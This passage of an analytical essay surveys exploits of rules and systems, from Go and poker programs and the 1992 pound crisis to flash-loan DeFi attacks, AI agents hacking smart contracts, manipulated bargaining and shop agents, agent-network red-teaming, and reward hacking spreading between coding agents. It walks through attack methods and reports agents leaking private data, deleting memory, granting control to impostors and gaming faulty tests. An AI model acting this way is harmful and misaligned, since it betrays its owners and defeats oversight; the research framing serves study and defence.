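Poker researchers had found a large gap between winning and being hard to exploit several years before. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling studied programs for no-limit Texas hold'em in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). The full game is too big to solve, so many programs treat similar hands as if they were the same. Against an opponent that knew their strategies, the programs that did this lost more than 3 big blinds a hand on average. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes at the start of a hand, while the other usually puts in half as much. A player who folded every hand would therefore lose

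(1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 big blinds a hand

So a program that had come second or third in that year's computer poker competition could lose far more against the right opponent than a player who folded every hand. The method finds only a lower limit on the loss, so the true losses may be higher. Programs could avoid grouping hands, but then they had to consider very few bet sizes, which also made them easy to exploit.

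Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that opponents could learn to exploit simulated humanoid robots that had trained by self-play. Those robots performed below human level, so they may have lost only because they lacked skill. That possibility led the researchers to study KataGo, a very strong Go program.

In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, against a league of opponents rather than only against copies of itself. The league included exploiters, programs trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main players. The Go researchers describe this kind of training as a promising alternative to plain self-play.

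*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared fighters in the game Street Fighter that were trained with a league or a similar growing population of opponents to one trained in single-player mode. Almost all the fighters trained against other players were harder to exploit, but a newly trained exploiter eventually beat every one of them more than half the time. The training may still have been worthwhile because it made exploitation harder, but it didn't come close to producing a strategy that nobody could exploit.

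Other methods aim more directly for strategies that are hard to exploit. Counterfactual regret minimization repeatedly shifts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better in past play, and a program using it beat professional poker players. Another of these methods, DeepNash, plays Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. Tseng and colleagues think that such methods might find and remove cyclic attacks during training, but they haven't tried this on Go.

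### Is KataGo still superhuman?

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argued that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. A person can give such a program nine free moves and still win, so calling it superhuman sounds odd.

On the other side are the ratings. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with only 512 visits would have a rating of about 4,500 on a scale where the best human stood at 3,845. The usual formula for such ratings predicts that the human would win about

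1 ÷ (1 + 10^(655/400)) ≈ 2%

of their games. But the estimate assumes that strength is transitive, so that a program which beats strong players will beat the players they beat. The researchers point out this assumption themselves, and their adversary is a clear exception to it. The rating predicts results against opponents who play Go in the usual way, as KataGo's opponents had nearly always done.

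Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He also had two handicap stones, which put him 18.5 points ahead at the start, with a 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points. The report describes a quiet contest over territory, unlike a cyclic attack. So in ordinary play the best human needed a two-stone handicap and plenty of time to win the match, and KataGo still won one game and recovered seven points in the last.

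KataGo is probably best described as superhuman at ordinary Go but worse than a careful beginner in its worst case. Arguing over whether to call it superhuman overall may not be worth much effort. Someone using it to review games needs to know how well it ordinarily plays, while someone betting money on it against strangers needs to know how badly it can play.

KataGo's play is superhuman but not perfect. Husna and Müller (2024) studied this gap by testing it on endgame puzzles for which another program can compute the best moves. Wang and colleagues' paper includes a hand-built position in which Black can always win with one simple rule, connecting two of its groups whenever White tries to separate them and otherwise connecting any two others. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games.

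### What Go can tell us about other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go ought to be one of the easiest places to build a robust system. The program is far better than people on average, and an attacker can choose only among legal moves. Because Go is inherently a contest, a program in principle doesn't have to give up strength against ordinary opponents to become safer against exploiters. A customer-service agent has none of these advantages. If great skill and some straightforward defences can't remove even one well-understood weakness in Go, it would be unwise to expect them to remove the weaknesses of a customer-service agent.

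That argument is persuasive as a warning, but Go is also unusually convenient for attackers. They can run their own copy of the program indefinitely without the owner noticing. Every game ends with a clear result, and an adversary can learn from enormous numbers of games against a target that doesn't change during the attack. A model would be harder to attack in this way if its company kept it on its own servers, limited how often each customer could use it and updated it after seeing odd losses. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a win rate against KataGo cannot be applied to a system that does something else.

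Keeping the model private may give less protection than it seems, though. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the records of games against one open-source program. People later used the attack successfully against FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

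## What do market exploits show about rules that assume honest or limited traders?

Wang and colleagues had to pay for the computing power they used to beat KataGo, but a trader who exploits a weakness in a market's rules makes money, usually at the expense of someone who notices the loss. Market exploits therefore tend to be recorded with a date and a sum of money, unlike flaws in Go programs and image classifiers. Many of the exploited rules had worked well for a long time because traders were honest or nobody had enough money to break them.

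### The pound in 1992

In October 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members promised to keep their currencies close to agreed rates. The pound could move 6% either side of its central rate of 2.95 German marks, so its floor was about 2.77 marks. If it fell that far, the Bank of England had to buy pounds from anyone who wanted to sell them.

The government hoped the promise would bring down inflation, and underlying inflation did fall from 9.5% to 4% in two years. In *Black Wednesday*, Alan Budd (2005) attributes part of the fall to people's belief in the promise. Budd, who was the Treasury's chief economic adviser when Britain left the ERM, recalls that the currency markets stayed confident in Britain's membership until the last week.

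But the floor also offered traders a cheap bet. Suppose a trader borrows £100 million and sells it at the floor for 277 million marks. If the pound then drops to 2.40 marks, which is within the range where it settled after Britain left, the marks will buy

277 ÷ 2.40 ≈ £115 million

The trader repays the loan and keeps £15 million. If the pound stays at the floor instead, the trader loses only the interest on the loan, which at 10% a year is about £190,000 a week, less whatever the marks earn.

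The government could have stopped such bets by raising interest rates until borrowing pounds cost too much, or by buying pounds for longer than traders could sell them. Unemployment had already risen from 1.7 million to 2.8 million, which made high rates painful. The Bank's reserves were also limited. The Independent reports that the Bank sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in the months before the crisis. On 16 September 1992 the government raised rates from 10% to 12% and promised 15%, but traders didn't believe the promise and kept selling. Britain left the ERM that evening. George Soros, the best known of the speculators, made about £1 billion.

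Even in a market, the cost of an exploit depends on what it is compared with. The Treasury minute *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered*, released in 2005, put the government's loss at £3.3 billion. Most of this was profit the government would have made by keeping its foreign currency until the pound fell. Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* puts the reserves lost in supporting the pound at £800 million.

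The ERM's rules had been public from the start, so the flaw was no secret. Soros thought the pound was overvalued, but Budd points out that it later returned to about 2.95 marks and stayed there for years. Budd finds it extremely difficult to say whether Britain could have stayed in the ERM, since a speculative attack depends partly on whether traders expect the currency to survive it. With the same reserves, the floor might have held for much longer if traders had thought the government was more willing to tolerate high interest rates.

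### A forced sale that others can see coming

Many investment firms have rules that make them sell when prices fall, or lenders who can force them to. Such a rule may be sensible for a small firm, but it becomes dangerous when the firm is large and its rivals know it must sell.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model what happens next. In their model, the price of a share depends on how many shares the large traders hold:

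price = μ − λ × (S − X)

Here μ is the share's eventual value, S is the total number of shares, X is the number that large traders hold, and λ is how far the price must fall for ordinary investors to take one more share. Suppose μ is $140, S is 40 million, and λ is $1 per million shares. If two large traders hold 10 million shares each, ordinary investors hold the other 20 million, so the price is $140 − $20 = $120 and each large trader's holding is worth $1.2 billion on paper.

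If one trader has to sell everything and the other does nothing, the price slides from $120 to $110. The seller gets an average of $115 a share, or $1.15 billion. But the other trader can profit by selling too. If both sell at the same pace, the price falls to $100, and each gets an average of $110 a share, or $1.1 billion. The second trader then buys its shares back at an average of $105 as the price recovers to $110. It ends up with the same number of shares and an extra $50 million, which is the amount its trading cost the forced seller.

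A firm that estimates its selling costs from ordinary days will get them wrong, because on those days its rivals buy when prices look low. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that the same traders steady prices most of the time and destabilize them in a crisis. These traders can profit by pushing a solvent firm into a forced sale. Their model predicts that such attacks are most severe when there are few predatory traders.

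The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. *Business Week* alleged that Goldman Sachs and others traded this way against Long-Term Capital Management, a very large hedge fund, when it was in trouble in 1998. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite a study by Cai, which found that traders in Chicago had exploited what they knew about the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures.

Openness can make the problem worse. A fund that publishes its holdings helps its lenders judge the risk, but it also tells rivals what it might have to sell. When the bank UBS Warburg proposed to take over Enron's traders but not their trading positions, opponents objected that the traders would know exactly what Enron still held.

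### Lending against a quoted price

A *blockchain* is a record of payments that many computers keep jointly. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. People use smart contracts to run exchanges, lenders and investment funds without a bank. Usually anyone can read the code and send it instructions, so an attacker can look for flaws and exploit them directly.

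The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in 2016. Its withdrawal code sent an investor's money before reducing the investor's balance. That June, an attacker withdrew money to a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as each payment arrived. The balance had not yet changed, so the fund paid again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth over $50 million. An honest investor would have had no reason to request a second withdrawal during the first.

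Most Ethereum users then agreed to alter the blockchain to return investors' money. A minority argued that the code's result should stand, and they still maintain the unaltered version as Ethereum Classic.

Other flaws were safe as long as few people had the large sums needed to exploit them. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains how *flash loans* removed that protection. On Ethereum, either all the steps of a transaction take effect or none do, so a lender can require repayment within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender keeps its money. The lender therefore needs no collateral and can lend its entire fund to a stranger. In September 2020 the largest provider, Aave, had more than $1 billion available at a fee of 0.09%.

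To see how much this matters, take an exchange that consists of a pool of two currencies, 1,000 X and 1,000 Y. Many such exchanges keep the product of the two amounts constant, here at 1,000,000, and quote a price equal to their ratio, here 1 Y for each X. Ignore all fees. A trader who adds 1,000 Y brings the pool to 2,000 Y, so it must end up with 500 X, and the trader receives the other 500. The quoted price is now

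2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 Y for each X

Suppose a separate lending program takes its prices from this pool and lends up to 75% of the value of a borrower's collateral. It values the trader's 500 X at 2,000 Y and lends 1,500 Y against them. The trader spent 1,000 Y and never repays the loan, so the trader ends up 500 Y ahead.

The lender is left with 500 X, which are worth only 500 Y elsewhere, so it has lost 1,000 Y. The missing 500 Y go to whoever notices that the pool's price is wrong, buys 500 X elsewhere for 500 Y, and sells them to the pool for 1,000 Y.

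A poorer trader could not have done this. For someone who adds an amount a of Y, the gain is

0.75 × a × (1 + a/1,000) − a

With 100 Y, the attacker would lose 17.5 Y. The attack is profitable only if a is more than about 333, a third of what the pool holds. If the pool held $30 million of each currency, few people could afford to try. With a flash loan, the attacker borrows the 1,000 Y, repays it out of the 1,500, and needs almost no money of their own.

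On 18 February 2020 an attacker did nearly this to bZx, a lender that took its prices from two exchanges. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ether from bZx in a flash loan and used part of it to buy sUSD, a token normally worth about a dollar. The purchases more than doubled the token's price on both exchanges. The attacker then bought more sUSD on a market where the price had not moved, and borrowed 6,799 ether from bZx with all the sUSD as collateral. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker had made 2,381 ether, worth over $600,000, and had paid a transaction fee of $119.

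A different flash-loan attack on bZx had earned about $350,000 three days earlier. Qin and colleagues calculated that with better-chosen amounts the two attacks could have made $1.1 million and $829,500, and their program found those amounts in less than 13 milliseconds. A more capable attacker could therefore have taken more through the same flaws.

Most flash loans are not attacks. Borrowers used the thousands that Aave issued in its first months mainly to close price gaps between exchanges and to pay off loans whose collateral had become too small.

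### Is it theft to use a rule as written?

Without a flash loan, Avraham Eisenberg nearly emptied Mango Markets, an exchange that also let users borrow against their trading positions. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how he did it. In October 2022 he opened two accounts, using one to bet that Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise and the other to bet that it would fall. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which drove up its price, and borrowed against the winning bet. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, so he could borrow against the other bet too. He ended up with about $110 million, nearly everything on the platform, though he later returned about $67 million. Four days afterwards, he called the scheme a "highly profitable trading strategy" on Twitter.

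A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not shown that he told the platform anything false. Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and its program measured the market value of his collateral without relying on any statement from him. The judge also threw out the two commodities convictions, but only because prosecutors had not shown that the crimes took place in New York. WilmerHale points out that the judge found Eisenberg had manipulated the price, and that prosecutors might be able to bring that charge elsewhere.

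The ruling therefore gives only limited support to the slogan "code is law", the idea that people may do anything a blockchain program allows. The prosecutors appealed in December 2025. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, which customers are not free to deceive. No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

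In a newer case, involving another exchange, Uranium Finance, the defendant, a cybersecurity consultant, argued that he did nothing malicious with its code (Law360, *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). In October 2026, a jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering after about two hours (Law360, *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*).

"Code is law" seems hard to defend as a general principle. Depositors accept a program's rules because they expect them to work roughly as described, and few would have lent to Mango if they had known what the rules permitted. But the judge's view of the wire fraud charge is also reasonable, since a fraud conviction should require deception. For designers of lending programs, the dispute matters mainly because punishment lowers what an attacker can expect to gain, though it does little to deter people the police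 can't identify.

### AI agents that search for flawed contracts

Smart contracts also make it unusually easy to measure an AI model's hacking skills in money. A tester can copy the state of a blockchain into a simulator, let the model attack, and count the money it would have taken. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in 2025 in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. Unlike AI agents that bargain with each other in simulated markets, these agents faced fixed programs that couldn't change their terms or withdraw.

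The team collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550.1 million. Some of the original attacks might have appeared in the models' training data, so the team separately examined contracts exploited after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts (56%), for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, so the total is a poor measure of what a typical flaw is worth.

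A harder test used 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found the same two flaws. One contract had a function that let users estimate their rewards, but its developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only, so every estimate added tokens to the user's balance. The other contract let anyone collect fees if the person who launched a token had not named a recipient.

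The two attacks would have brought in $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218 before labor costs. That is a poor return, but an attacker who first ruled out the least promising contracts would spend less, and the cost also falls as models improve. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of text tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%.

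The experiment used no real money, and its figures slightly overstate what real attackers could take because each agent started with a million coins of the blockchain's currency. Few thieves have that much, although flash loans can often make up the difference. But the flaws were real, and four days after the agents found the fee flaw, somebody used it to take about $1,000. The developers of the other contract never answered the team's warning, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money and returned it to its owners.

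In May 2026 Cheng, Lucas and colleagues repeated the test in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, using 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, later than any of the models' training data. Given eight attempts at each, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 cases and took $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million. The total for the best models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, faster than before. The new total isn't directly comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts were different and some held more money.

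### When losses lead to repairs

Exploits also lead governments to replace rules. Within a month of leaving the ERM, the British government had adopted an inflation target, which gave speculators no fixed price to sell against. Underlying inflation stayed between 1.5% and 3.5% from early 1993 until at least 2004, when Budd gave his lecture. He calls ERM membership a political catastrophe but an economic triumph, partly because of when Britain left. But he doesn't credit the crisis with teaching officials how to design the new system.

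Rules that survive in a market have also been better tested than the shop's agent was after its year of honest customers. Anyone who can break a contract that openly holds $100 million can take the money, so the contract's survival suggests that nobody with the necessary skill has found a way. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an attack yields depends mainly on how much the contract holds, and hardly at all on how complicated the code is, so a contract holding $500 may have survived only because nobody bothered to attack it.

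A system's long survival shows only that no past attacker has managed to exploit its flaws. Balancer, an exchange that had been running for more than five years, lost over $120 million in November 2025 because of the direction in which its code rounded numbers. Other systems can also remain vulnerable after an attack has made a flaw public. The attack on The DAO worked because an outside program could call the fund's code again before the first call had finished. This weakness, called re-entrancy, became one of the best known in smart contracts, yet *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) reports that an attacker later used a flash loan to exploit it at Grim Finance. The attacks on bZx in February 2020 cost less than a million dollars each, and an explanation of them was published within weeks. The same survey lists seven later attacks involving flash loans, from October 2020 to April 2022, with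 losses of $24 million to $200 million each and $647 million in total.

A loss is small enough to learn from if the victim can absorb it and others with the same flaw can fix theirs before an attacker reaches them. Britain lost £3.3 billion, less than £60 per person, and the government could change its policy at once. Mango lost nearly everything in one attack, so its depositors had to hope that Eisenberg would give some of it back. In 1998 the Federal Reserve worried that a forced sale of Long-Term Capital Management's holdings would cause large losses at firms that had never dealt with it, before those firms could learn anything from its failure.

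A designer can sometimes limit the first loss. If the lender in the pool example refused to lend more than 100 Y in total against X, the flaw would remain, but nobody could take more than 100 Y before a person investigated. Such a limit works less well when many programs share the same code, because a capable attacker will attack them all. On one contract in the 2025 study, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation and stopped, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw on every pool that had it.

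## What happens when AI agents meet others that try to exploit them?

An AI agent that buys or sells on someone's behalf reads whatever the other side writes. This gives an attacker many more ways to exploit it than they would have with a smart contract, which follows its code and can't be persuaded to accept a bad deal. To measure how much an agent's vulnerability to manipulation matters, researchers can have the same agent deal with an ordinary partner and then with one that is trying to cheat it.

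### Absurd offers for coffee beans

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, Microsoft Research, May 2026) sets up a market with one seller and one buyer. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. Selling below $4 is worse for the seller than walking away. For example, a seller who accepts $2 a bean for all ten gives up $40 worth of beans for $20.

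GPT-5 first played both buyer and seller for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, and every round ended in a deal that benefited both. By the rule of three, the seller's owner could be 95% confident that the seller would make a loss in at most 0.3% of rounds against similar buyers.

The researchers then gave the buyer a manipulative strategy. Models asked to invent such strategies had produced textbook ones, such as opening with an extreme offer or appealing to authority. So the team gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, one at a time, and had it turn each into about 12 bargaining tactics, for a pool of about 30,000. The article on activation functions, which are components of neural networks, inspired a buyer whose wallet was mathematically unable to pay more than $3 a bean. Another buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2.

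With GPT-5 as the buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of rounds, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. If GPT-5's loss rate had been 0.5% against ordinary buyers too, the chance of 1,000 rounds without a loss would have been

0.995^1,000 ≈ 0.7%

So the strategies probably made GPT-5 more likely to lose money. But the article's claim that they "reliably succeeded" fits Qwen3-4B better than GPT-5, which avoided a loss 199 times out of 200. A buyer who tried 200 of the strategies at random would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Huang and colleagues don't report how often a strategy that worked once works again, so we can't tell whether the buyer could repeat that success.

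The researchers suggest that the strategies worked because safety training mostly covers tricks that fool people. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, judged the models' answers and designed the attacks used in testing. Few people would believe in a coffee treaty, so models have seen few such claims, and a helpful model plays along. This hypothesis fits the observation that sellers often refused low prices when the buyer simply demanded them but accepted the same prices when the buyer had a strange story. But the researchers give no loss rate for textbook tactics, so it is hard to tell how much the strangeness mattered.

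A deal that benefits both sides can still be very lopsided. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up with newer models, measured the share of the available gain that agents won for their user. All four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored close to zero when buying a product from a seller that wasn't trying to manipulate them. Manipulative sellers hardly changed the scores because there was almost nothing left to take.

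The same models did better at arranging meetings for a user, but the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell substantially when the other side was adversarial. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often refused to deal with such partners. The small change in the shopping agents' scores is not evidence that they were robust, because they were giving nearly everything away to everyone, adversarial or not.

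### One liar among four sources

Agents also depend on others for information. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which a Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It had to rely on four scripted scouts, who each reported on part of that world, such as the speed of a certain route. One scout lied about things that mattered to the decision, at a rate the researchers set. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

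Anthropic compared the models with two fixed rules. One averaged all the scouts' reports. The other stopped using a scout's reports once two other scouts had contradicted it. In the route task, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Across the scenarios Anthropic tried, newer models came closer to the rule that detects the liar.

If all four scouts had been honest, averaging their reports would have worked well, and nobody would have noticed that a model couldn't detect a liar. According to Anthropic, every model it tested knows in the abstract that sources can have motives of their own, but the models don't tend to act on this without prompting. Telling a model to distrust everyone could cause other errors. In a companion test, the facts known to all four agents in a group pointed to the wrong option, and only individual members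 knew the decisive ones. To choose correctly, those members had to speak up and the others had to believe them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but no other model's groups did so more than 36% of the time.

The scripted liar was a fairly easy opponent. It lied at the same rate whatever the model did, so it kept producing contradictions. A liar with a goal could tell the truth for nine decisions and lie only on the tenth, when the most was at stake. In another way, the test was harder than real use has to be, because the models were not warned that some sources lie, and a developer can give an agent that warning. The 62% shows how the Sonnet models behaved under these conditions and does not predict how any real agent would behave. Mythos 5 did much better under the same conditions.

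### When the attacker supplies the witnesses

Checking one source against others works only if most of them are independent. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, and the agents posted in forums, sent messages, traded and voted on each other's posts. They ran on several OpenAI models and had built up weeks of shared history.

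In one attack, three fake accounts with official-sounding names told an agent about an audit that didn't exist. Each account named the other two as people who could confirm the story, so an agent that checked with them was asking the attacker. One victim gave the attacker the names of five agents it had messaged privately and a summary of each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one of them replied that several accounts saying the same thing didn't prove they had any authority.

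Anthropic's better rule would also have failed if three of the four scouts had told the same lie, because it would have excluded the honest scout for contradicting them. When anyone can register new accounts, an attacker can easily create such a majority.

Other attacks on the platform spread through honest agents. A tester sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game, which told it to look up its owner's private wallet data, send it back, and pass the instructions on to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls at the owners' expense. Huang and colleagues later wrote that messages like this spread through more than 100 agents, but there were six in the original account of the test.

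In a third case, the attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and asked it to report on that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and within five messages the target had disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The target never had contact with the attacker. Each agent acted as a helpful colleague might, so testing either one alone would probably have missed the problem.

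A few agents also became more careful without anyone telling them to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research does not report success rates for most of its attacks, so it is unclear how much the added caution protected the agents.

### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

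In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave human attackers more freedom. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools and messaging services. They had email accounts and long-term memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines.

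One agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. In another case, an attacker changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had been talking, the agent compared the permanent account numbers and refused to comply. The attacker then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. This time the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the attacker administrative control. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this method.

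A third attacker persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" kept in an online document the attacker could still edit. The attacker added holidays with special duties, such as trying to talk other agents into shutting down. The agent refused about half the time. After each refusal, the attacker reworded the duty, sometimes using the agent's own explanation, and the agent eventually complied every time. A test with one attempt per duty would have found a failure rate of about 50%.

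The agents also resisted several attacks. One decoded a hidden message, recognized it as an attempt to steal data and refused to spread it. It also rejected instructions in an image and more than 14 versions of a fake system command. Other agents refused to forge the sender of an email or to tamper with stored messages. Two agents disagreed about whether to trust a researcher who kept asking for access to files, then discussed it and agreed on the more cautious policy. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in the memory of the agent that had promised to change.

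One of these successes involved a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A researcher posing as the agents' owner emailed two agents to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. To make sure, they asked the person using the chat account, who claimed to be the real owner, but an impostor would have given the same answer. The flawed check did no harm because nobody had stolen the account.

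Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such flaws exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for use by several people and that strangers should not be able to message them directly. Following that advice would have prevented some of these attacks, but fewer people could have used the agents.

### A vending machine and seventy journalists

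The shop in the opening example closely resembles a real one. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's office, run by a version of Claude named Claudius. It lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Claudius later got newer models, better tools and a second agent as its manager. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), these changes largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith.

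Staff could still trick Claudius easily. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee told Claudius that a whole department had voted for a certain option. Claudius believed this without evidence and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. The manager, which ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, was a weak safeguard. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents did business like a friend who wants to be nice.

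The Wall Street Journal installed a similar machine in its newsroom in November 2025. While only a handful of colleagues could message Claudius, it kept strictly to its rules. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

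A newer version with a manager agent resisted for a while. Then the first journalist came back with a forged company document and fake board minutes suspending the manager's authority. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

Claudius's early strictness would have been poor evidence of how it would handle a crowd. But its conversation history grew along with the number of attackers, and Anthropic and Andon Labs think the longer history may have made it lose track of its instructions. A large number of honest customers might have had the same effect. This version of Claude also had fewer safeguards than the public one, and the models used, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best.

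### How far can small experiments be trusted?

The journalists had a good story to gain and nothing to lose. A thief wouldn't write 140 messages to get free crisps, so most vending machines are probably safer than this one was. But a thief might write many more to an agent that controls a bank account, so this case can understate how likely an attack would be if the same agent had a more valuable job.

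Fixed lists of attacks have a more predictable bias. Huang and colleagues generated their strategies before the bargaining began and didn't use the results to improve them. GPT-5's 0.5% is an average over those strategies, so it is closer to a minimum for what a persistent buyer could achieve under the same rules. Nasr and colleagues' work on language models suggests that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be very large, though nobody seems to have measured it for bargaining.

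Defenders can also change the rules in their favour. A few lines of ordinary code that blocked any sale below $4 would have prevented every loss the coffee sellers made. The experimenters could count the losses exactly because they knew what a bean was worth to the seller. A real seller who knew that value could use it as the limit. A rule against forged minutes is much harder to write, because a real board is allowed to make goods free.

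These experiments are most useful for comparing models in identical conditions and for showing that a particular failure can happen. Few were designed to reproduce the conditions in which a given company's agent would work, so a company can't use them to predict how much its agent will lose.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from fellow agents that aren't trying to exploit it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, each with its design and main predictions recorded before it began. They covered 20,111 agent sessions, most of them with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agent that cheats first gains nothing when others copy it, so this is peer influence rather than an attack.

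Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too.

Part of that jump came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read that sentence and had no cheat to copy, 30 cheated. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one cheat to an empty record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. A single example therefore had a large effect, but for gpt-5.6-luna it was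 smaller than comparing 7% with 94% suggests.

An example of cheating may suggest to agents that cheating is allowed, or it may show them how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

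Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That doesn't establish a general difference between the companies' models, because in another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 positions, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the habit did not carry over. It did carry over in a smaller experiment where agents stayed in the same conversation. In that experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty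 test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Someone who wanted a team of agents to break a rule might therefore only need to get one violation past the automatic check, though Vaid didn't test such an attack.

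## Which errors in an AI's reasoning could a stronger adversary exploit?

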